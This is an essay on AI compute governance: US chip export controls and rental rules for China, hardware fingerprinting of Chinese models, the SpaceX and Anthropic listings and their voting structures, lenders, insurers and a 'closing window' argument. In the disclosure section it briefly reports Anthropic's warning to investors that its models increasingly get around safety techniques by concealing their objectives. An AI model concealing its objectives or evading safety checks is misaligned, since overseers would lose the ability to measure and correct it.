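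The H200 was an exception. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Independent laboratories had to test the chips, though the terms did not require testing of the models that would run on them. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff.

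According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy, and several obtained about 10,000 chips each. Beijing withheld permission for most of the rest, leaving about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

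The companies evidently wanted the chips on American terms, but their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones. A state may accept several years of worse results to escape a foreign supplier, even though its companies care most about their next model. Any terms a supplier offers are therefore less effective, because the developer may not be free to accept them.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of the chips and related products in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Six days later, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned on November 12 and was the loudest advocate of selling to China. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After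 Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that President Trump had pressed for his return. A developer that planned its training around American chips would have had to anticipate each of these reversals.

### Renting chips abroad

From 2023, Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but apparently they could rent them. The October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether this included selling computing time to such an entity. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Soon after the rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of accelerators, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

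Chinese developers rented large amounts of compute overseas. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, were going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). If the United States closed both routes completely, China would need about 60% more compute from its remaining sources to compensate.

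On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule against such rentals, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced ones, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

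A developer could still train a small model under this limit, but a run that takes two and a half months on 2,500 Blackwell chips would take about 19 months on 330. The developer could try to spread the run over several data centers, but BIS counts linked sites together.

The rule also gives data-center operators some of the duties that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. An operator that later rents installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit also needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS therefore keeps some control over chips after they arrive, but it would struggle to detect a violation by an operator that hides its customers.

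The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once doubted it had that power. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises them to check their contracts promptly.

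Nvidia itself had started to limit such business. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-center operators that more than half of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. So a private supplier used its leverage over intermediaries, though apparently to comply with export controls rather than to make models safer.

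### Which chips trained which models

Chinese developers have good reason to be vague about their hardware, since they may want to hide their use of banned chips and can please Beijing by praising Huawei's. The best public evidence about their hardware comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which examined the models' published weights.

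Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with pseudo-random numbers. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects which weight gets which number. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, have 132 cores, whereas Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. The researchers searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for those that reproduced the trace.

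The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of that size, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result exceeds random variation), whereas the strongest evidence for each Blackwell model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The table adds developers' own claims about Chinese chips.

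| Developer | Model | Hardware | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | Fingerprint |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | Fingerprint |
| MiniMax | M3, June 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | Fingerprint |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | Fingerprint |
| Alibaba | Newest readable Qwen models | Nvidia Hopper | Fingerprint |
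| Zhipu | Newest readable GLM models | Nvidia Hopper | Fingerprint |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image, January 2026 | Huawei Ascend | Company claim |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 8,192 Ascend chips | Company's technical report |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | "AI ASIC superpods", maker unnamed | Company claim; no Nvidia fingerprint found |

A fingerprint identifies only the chips that created the starting weights. A developer could then train the model on a different cluster, though it would have little reason to. AMD's chips could produce a similar pattern if they were configured in an odd way, but the researchers ruled this out for V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the others.

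The fingerprints do not show whether a developer bought, smuggled or rented the chips. BIS has not reported licensing any Blackwell sale to China, so any Blackwell chips inside China are probably there illegally. If DeepSeek or Moonshot rented them in Malaysia, it may not have broken any rule BIS was enforcing at the time. *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a recent deal between Tencent and Oracle as evidence that American companies could rent chips to Chinese ones.

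Huawei's report on Pangu Ultra shows that a large language model can be trained on Ascend. GLM-Image is an image generator, so Zhipu's claim about it doesn't establish that the company can train its main language models on Ascend. Running a finished model on Ascend is easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend for inference. Zhipu's 2026 report on GLM-5 describes adapting the finished model to run on Ascend.

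These training runs were small enough to be hard to stop. Unemployment Labs estimates that each used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The largest of these clusters would have less than 2% as many GPUs as Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. But the estimates cover only final runs, and developers use far more compute to run experiments and serve customers. Controls that let a few thousand chips through may therefore fail to stop a developer from training a particular model, but still limit how many people can use it.

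### Ascend beside Nvidia

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 NVL72 in April 2025. Nvidia has since introduced the faster Rubin generation, and Huawei planned to release its next generation, the Ascend 950, in 2026.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
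| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed at 16-bit precision (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's and has more than three times as much memory, but each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, and the system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same calculations. China can build power plants quickly, so electricity matters less than the number of chips Huawei can get.

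Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, China's largest, because American rules keep Huawei from using TSMC. SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China. It prints fine patterns by running each wafer through older machines several times, which takes longer and raises the risk that a defect ruins a chip. TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's earlier chips to fill another company's order, without knowing they were for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened foundries' checks on such customers, and the November 2026 rule tightened them again.

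Memory may be the tighter limit on Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 export ban for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei depends on smuggling or on Chinese memory makers that are still learning to produce this memory.

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 62,000 of the Blackwell chips in the table, less than twice the number reportedly going into ByteDance's Malaysian site. McGuire (2025) estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could miss or beat these forecasts by a wide margin, but it would need to grow enormously just to keep pace with Nvidia.

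### The gap between Chinese models and the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. This estimate covers open-weight models from every country, but the best ones are mostly Chinese.

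These figures show that the controls have not kept Chinese models years behind, which was the strongest hope for them. The figures are much weaker evidence of how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. Developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, so a lab with little compute needs fewer resources to follow a leader than to lead. Benchmarks also measure what a model can do, not how many customers its developer can serve.

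Developers with access to Nvidia's chips built most of the leading Chinese models, so those models can't show what the same developers would achieve with Huawei's Ascend chips alone. The rule on rentals may provide a better test if BIS enforces it. A widening gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 would suggest that rented chips had mattered a great deal, although American developers might also have sped up.

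### Did the controls create a rival?

Critics of the controls argue that the restrictions gave Huawei its customers. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). He has an obvious commercial interest, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports his argument. Kessler estimates that the chips held in Hong Kong had nearly four times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2025 output. China gave up that capacity, at least temporarily, to protect a market for its own chips.

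Defenders of the controls can cite Chinese buyers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, but said China was "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

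Defenders of the export controls have the better case for the next few years, because Huawei can't yet replace the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent and buy. The critics' case grows stronger with time. China already wanted independence and was subsidizing its chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave companies such as Tencent and Alibaba a reason to help pay for that independence. If SMIC and China's memory makers catch up, the United States will not get this leverage back.

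Using the leverage has cost Nvidia little so far. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress replied that other customers' backlog would prevent any effect on total revenue.

The United States as a whole is more exposed, because China has chokepoints too. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its mineral controls helped persuade Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Beijing suspended its mineral ban in November 2025 and extended the suspension on November 24, 2026, a week after it had threatened to retaliate against the rental rule. It can still end the truce if Washington goes further.

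The dispute could also affect cooperation on safety. The two governments were about to hold their first dialogue on AI safety when the rule came out, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi still agreed that week that humans should remain involved in military decisions, though neither has explained how anyone would verify this. No published American chip rule has made access to chips depend on how a Chinese developer tests or releases its models.

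### Could a Western developer use Chinese compute?

American law makes it very risky for a Western developer under pressure from its suppliers to turn to Huawei. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning applies to European as well as American companies. A 2018 US law also bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei's telecommunications equipment, so a developer that sells to the federal government could lose those sales if its Huawei systems fell under the ban.

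A developer that rented a data center in China would avoid buying the chips but would still be using them. It would also have to put its model weights where the Chinese government could seize or copy them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced weights, but BIS never enforced it and withdrew that part in November 2026. Other export and security laws might still apply, and the developer's investors and government customers would surely object.

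The political risk is also growing. The US government is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A government considering such a rule is unlikely to tolerate a frontier developer training on Chinese hardware. Huawei also has few chips to spare, and Chinese developers still look abroad for compute, so a Western developer could not credibly threaten to leave Nvidia or a cloud company for Huawei.

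## Stock market listings and self-insurance

A developer that lists on a stock market can raise money from millions of buyers, so no single bank, state fund or private investor can hold up its next funding round. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19. Both companies sold voting shares, but the buyers cannot outvote the founders even by voting together.

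### The two offerings

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised in the offering | $75.0 billion, or $85.7 billion with the underwriters' extra shares | $81.3 billion |
| Offer price and first trade | $135, then $150 | $83, then $111.50 |
| Value at the offer price | About $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion, including employees' options |
| Shares sold to the public | Class A, one vote each | Class A, one vote each |
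| Largest block of votes | Musk, with 85.1% when SpaceX filed | The seven co-founders, with about 61% |
| Who elects most directors | Holders of Class B shares, chiefly Musk | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic's offering as the largest ever. That is true if the extra shares underwriters can sell are excluded, but SpaceX raised more once its underwriters had sold theirs. Anthropic's underwriters had a similar option.

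Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers. It raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them above its range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion of the proceeds goes to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold.

AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement. All six provide chips or computing capacity that Anthropic needs, and they now lose money if its shares fall. The sum is small for companies of their size, so it probably wouldn't deter them from refusing to supply Anthropic if they badly wanted to. But one of TSMC's advantages as an intermediary was that it had no stake in any particular developer's success, and it has given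 up some of that advantage by buying the shares.

### Who can outvote the founders

SpaceX has two main classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the time of filing, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). By a rough calculation from those percentages, SpaceX would have to issue about 3.6 new Class A shares for every existing share, counting both classes, before the other shareholders combined could outvote him.

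Overseers of several large funds objected to this arrangement in a letter before SpaceX published its filing. They wrote that only Class B holders could remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal would require him, "as a mathematical matter", to vote against himself (Fortune (2026)). SpaceX kept the arrangement and still completed its offering.

Anthropic's founders hold their power as a group. A company that they own jointly, Founder LLC, has the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters however many other shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out two rules that limit it:

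- If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.
- The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days.

Financial Express reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares. That adds 11.2% to the founders' 50.1% and leaves 38.7% for everyone else. Suppose outside shareholders propose that Anthropic let independent evaluators test every model before release. In the table, everyone votes and a simple majority decides.

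| Company and situation | Votes held by others | Support needed among the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, Musk opposed | 14.9% | Impossible |
| Anthropic, at least four founders opposed | 38.7% | Impossible |
| Anthropic, three founders for, three against, one abstaining | 38.7% | Just over half |
| Anthropic, at least four founders in favor | 38.7% | None |

Outside shareholders in Anthropic need to persuade its founders rather than gather votes. Even a successful vote might not bind the company, because American shareholder proposals are usually advisory and the board decides how to respond. Outsiders also could not replace a majority of the board, because ordinary shareholder votes fill only three of its seven seats.

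Anthropic's investors had slightly more formal power before the listing, when holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Private investors gave up that seat in return for shares they can sell. Under the new structure, the trust and the founders can together elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

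Investors don't seem to have minded unequal voting rights much. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That record gives investors who care only about returns little reason to fight over voting rights.

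### The trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Formally, it is the only body outside management that could impose a safety condition over the founders' objections. It could choose directors who insist on outside testing, and those directors could replace a chief executive who refused it. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it has no authority over daily management or strategy.

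The trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of their careers, but it doesn't tell us what they would do in a crisis.

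Outsiders also cannot tell how easily the trust could be overruled. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule it if they act together with Anthropic's employees, whose Class E shares vote only on special matters. The employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public either, so it may contain other ways to change or dissolve the trust.

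Anthropic has a good argument for keeping investors out of these decisions. A shareholder who could force the company to test its models longer could also force it to release them sooner, and most shareholders want higher profits. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", and he could hardly make that promise without the Class F share.

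Meta is the counterexample. Mark Zuckerberg controls it through shares with extra votes. For years, its management resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. So shareholders do sometimes ask for safety measures, and a founder with enough votes can ignore them until a court or regulator intervenes.

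If enough founders leave Anthropic, control will pass mainly to the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's share of control does not expire.

### Disclosure, lawsuits and creditors

Public shareholders lack control, but in return they get information and legal claims. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, quarterly results and the risks it considers important, while a private company can mostly choose what to tell outsiders.

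The 90-day notice period and monthly rent in Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 became public only through SpaceX's S-1 filing. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) described the rent as a bright spot in SpaceX's accounts. The notice period bears directly on who could stop a developer, because it shows how quickly a rival might take back machines that Anthropic depends on.

Anthropic also warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan). Researchers had discussed this problem publicly for years, but the company is now legally accountable for how it describes the problem.

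American law gives buyers in a public offering a strong claim if the registration statement contains a material misstatement, because they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Their damages can't be measured from above the offer price, so Anthropic's shares would have to fall below $83, more than a quarter below their first trade, before these buyers could claim anything. If the price stood at $73 when they sued and all 980 million shares qualified, the claim could reach $9.8 billion, minus any part of the fall that had other causes. Later buyers can sue too, but they generally have to show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

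This liability covers what a company tells investors, not what its models do. A developer that warns that its models may be dangerous and then releases a dangerous one has not obviously misled anyone. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks, which informs investors and protects the company from liability to them.

A specific promise is more useful to a plaintiff than a vague one. On the day of the listing, Amodei also said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. However, thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If Anthropic later rushed a release, shareholders could sue, arguing that Amodei's statement was untrue when he made it. They might well lose, because courts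 tend to excuse vague assurances. A promise to complete a named test before every release would be much easier to enforce.

SpaceX has weakened even this check. Wang reported from excerpts of the filing that the company's governing documents send certain shareholder claims to arbitration and restrict where shareholders can bring them. Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders would also learn less from a dispute.

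Bondholders and banks have a more direct remedy than shareholders. They can typically demand early repayment if a borrower misses a payment or breaks a term of the loan, and holders of special voting shares cannot override that right. A lender could therefore write a safety condition into a loan and treat a breach as a default. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and borrowers with that rating often have to accept such terms.

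For now, though, Anthropic could repay a lender that became demanding. Its cash already covered the next year's commitments, and it raised about $105 billion more in November. The listing gave creditors better information about the company, but the money it raised reduced their leverage.

### What happened when banks left coal

Funders who dislike a company's conduct can also stop financing it, but this hurts the company only if nobody takes their place. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the coal industry. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, the economists Daniel Green and Boris Vallée measured how strict each bank's policy was on reducing or ending its lending to coal companies. Because companies tend to borrow from the same banks for years, Green and Vallée could compare coal companies that relied on strict banks with those whose banks kept lending, before and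 after the policies took effect.

The companies facing strong exit policies reduced their borrowing by about a quarter relative to the others, so other lenders evidently did not replace all of the lost credit. The policies also affected operations, since these companies were more likely to close coal-fired power plants. The comparison could overstate the effect if strict banks lent to companies that were going to shrink anyway, though the study's design reduces that risk.

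I would be cautious about applying this to AI developers, whose funders are in a very different mood.

Many banks were leaving coal at the same time, and the industry had few prospects to attract new lenders. Anthropic, by contrast, enlarged its offering because buyers wanted more shares than it had planned to sell. If it planned to borrow $40 billion and lost a quarter of that, as the coal companies did, it could raise the missing $10 billion by selling about 0.7% of the company at its offer price.

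The coal result applies better to data centers, which depend heavily on debt. When lenders refused to finance sites that OpenAI would own, it leased them instead. The lenders were worried about repayment, not safety, but the case shows that lenders can change a developer's plans even during a boom if enough of them refuse. They could do the same to Anthropic if its share price collapsed and it had to borrow to meet its commitments.

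### Insurers withdraw

Insurers began seeking to limit their coverage of AI before either listing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

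These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They could still put pressure on developers, because a customer that cannot get coverage has a reason to ask the developer to bear the loss.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover.

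Neither company appears to have announced a captive since then. Anthropic may not need one for ordinary claims, because another $1.5 billion settlement would use only about 1% of the cash it held in September. A captive would help very little in a catastrophe, because it can pay claims only from its owner's money or from cover bought from other insurers, and Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry has enough capacity.

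### What an outside insurer would have checked

Self-insurance gives a developer more reason to prevent accidents than it would have if an insurer paid for them. But the developer also loses the second opinion of an insurer whose own money is at risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a possible $1 billion loss and that a $5 million testing program would halve the chance of it. An outside insurer that puts the yearly chance at 2% would charge about $20 million for cover without the tests and $10 million with them, so the developer saves money by testing. If the developer insures itself and believes the chance is only 0.2%, it expects the tests to save just $1 million, so it skips them.

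The insurer could be wrong, since it has few past AI accidents to learn from. But it would at least ask questions before writing the policy, and it could refuse to renew if the answers got worse. A captive's managers can ask the same questions, but they work for the company they are questioning. If the captive buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), an outside firm will examine at least part of the risk.

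Neither kind of insurance gives a developer much reason to prevent harm that exceeds the value of everything it owns. A company worth $1.5 trillion that causes $3 trillion of damage can lose only $1.5 trillion, and an insurer would have capped its payment well below that.

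## Whether the time for attaching conditions is running out

Developers have found more suppliers, more kinds of chip and more shareholders. That suggests an argument for hurrying:

1. A supplier or funder can impose a safety condition only while the developer would rather accept it than lose that company's business.
2. Developers depend less and less on any one supplier or funder.
3. They are now signing contracts that last a decade or more, and whatever those contracts leave out will probably stay out until they expire.
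4. Anyone who wants to attach conditions therefore has to do it soon.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes a similar argument about governments. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, and asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. His plan would ban training runs above a compute limit and move all large clusters into monitored data centers. He lists 15 developments that could defeat it and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so he recommends acting early, while the measures are still easy to carry out.

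That advice depends on the cost of acting early. Let r be the probability that a condition turns out to be necessary, B its benefit in that case, K the cost of imposing it, and v the probability that the supplier still has its leverage when the need becomes clear. Acting now beats waiting if

rB − K > r × v × (B − K).

If r is 20%, B is $10 billion and K is $0.5 billion (all invented figures), acting now is better unless v is above 79%. But most of B goes to the public. A supplier that counts only a tenth of B would lose money on average by acting now, so it would wait even when acting now is better for society.

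Other writers draw different conclusions from the same trends, though none of them addresses private safety conditions directly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, also see a narrow window, but for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the paper, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and calls that lead fragile. A supplier who agrees that the lead is fragile will hesitate to slow down an American developer. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, describes cloud companies and developers as "too entangled to fail", which suggests that the suppliers' threats were never very credible.

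### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
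| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | xAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic used 48% of this compute and owned very little of it. Most of the rest belonged to the developer using it or its parent company, so cloud companies already had little chance to set terms for Google, Meta and xAI.

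OpenAI and Anthropic need cloud companies as a group almost as much as they did before, but they depend less on any one of them. Microsoft could once stop OpenAI from using any other cloud, and now it can withhold only its own machines. Together, though, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A law that binds all the large clouds would therefore still have a great deal of force.

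### The growing need for money

Developers may also find it harder to switch suppliers as they use more of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

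A developer that uses so much of the supply would struggle to replace a large supplier, so T, the time it needs to find other capacity, would rise. But the supplier would also struggle to find another customer that large. Both sides would lose more from a dispute, and it is hard to say which would give in.

The effect on funders is clearer. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If the leading developers used up the spare compute and still wanted to quadruple their own compute every year, that spending would have to more than double annually. The large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on chips and data centers, so much of the extra money would have to come from lenders and shareholders. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments in November were almost four times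 the sum of its September cash and the money from its share sales.

Lenders may well have more leverage over developers in 2029 than they have now, particularly if share prices fall. At the moment, investors are so eager to buy shares that no developer needs a demanding lender. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites reports that investors ordered six times as many Anthropic shares as the company offered.

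### How long the contracts last

Some contracts last as long as the argument assumes. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036, and OpenAI's leases in Ohio run for 20 years. But other decisions come much sooner. SpaceX can first give Anthropic notice in early 2027. Nvidia has an unused option to guarantee the last 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio, and Anthropic has not yet fixed the price of the TPUs due from 2028 to 2031.

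Developers are also growing so fast that old contracts soon cover only a small part of their needs. OpenAI's data-center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If its computing power keeps quadrupling each year, the chips it runs today will supply a sixteenth of that power in two years. A supplier that has set no conditions so far can still attach one to the next, larger order.

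Conditions have to go into a contract when the parties sign it, which is often years before the machines arrive. OpenAI has already signed contracts for much of its growth to 2032. Adding a safety term to one of them would require OpenAI's consent, unless a new law imposed the term on everyone.

### When a given model needs fewer chips

Better training methods weaken every condition that depends on access to compute. In the definition that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses, threefold algorithmic progress means that a developer can get the same performance a year later with a third of the compute. If a model needs N₀ chips today and efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, then after t years it needs

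N(t) = N₀ / kᵗ.

Barnett cites estimates of k from 3 to 60. The table starts from a model that takes 100,000 H100 chips to train and assumes the length of the training run stays the same. The last column shows when the model could be trained on 750 H100s, roughly the limit in the American rule on renting compute to Chinese companies.

| Yearly improvement | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 750 are enough |
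| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 | 1.2 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, because improvement at that rate would probably run into limits. Even at the top row's rate, a cloud company's refusal could stop a small developer from training today's best model for only a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a compute limit besides efficient training: a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, give a model more time to reason, or modify an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

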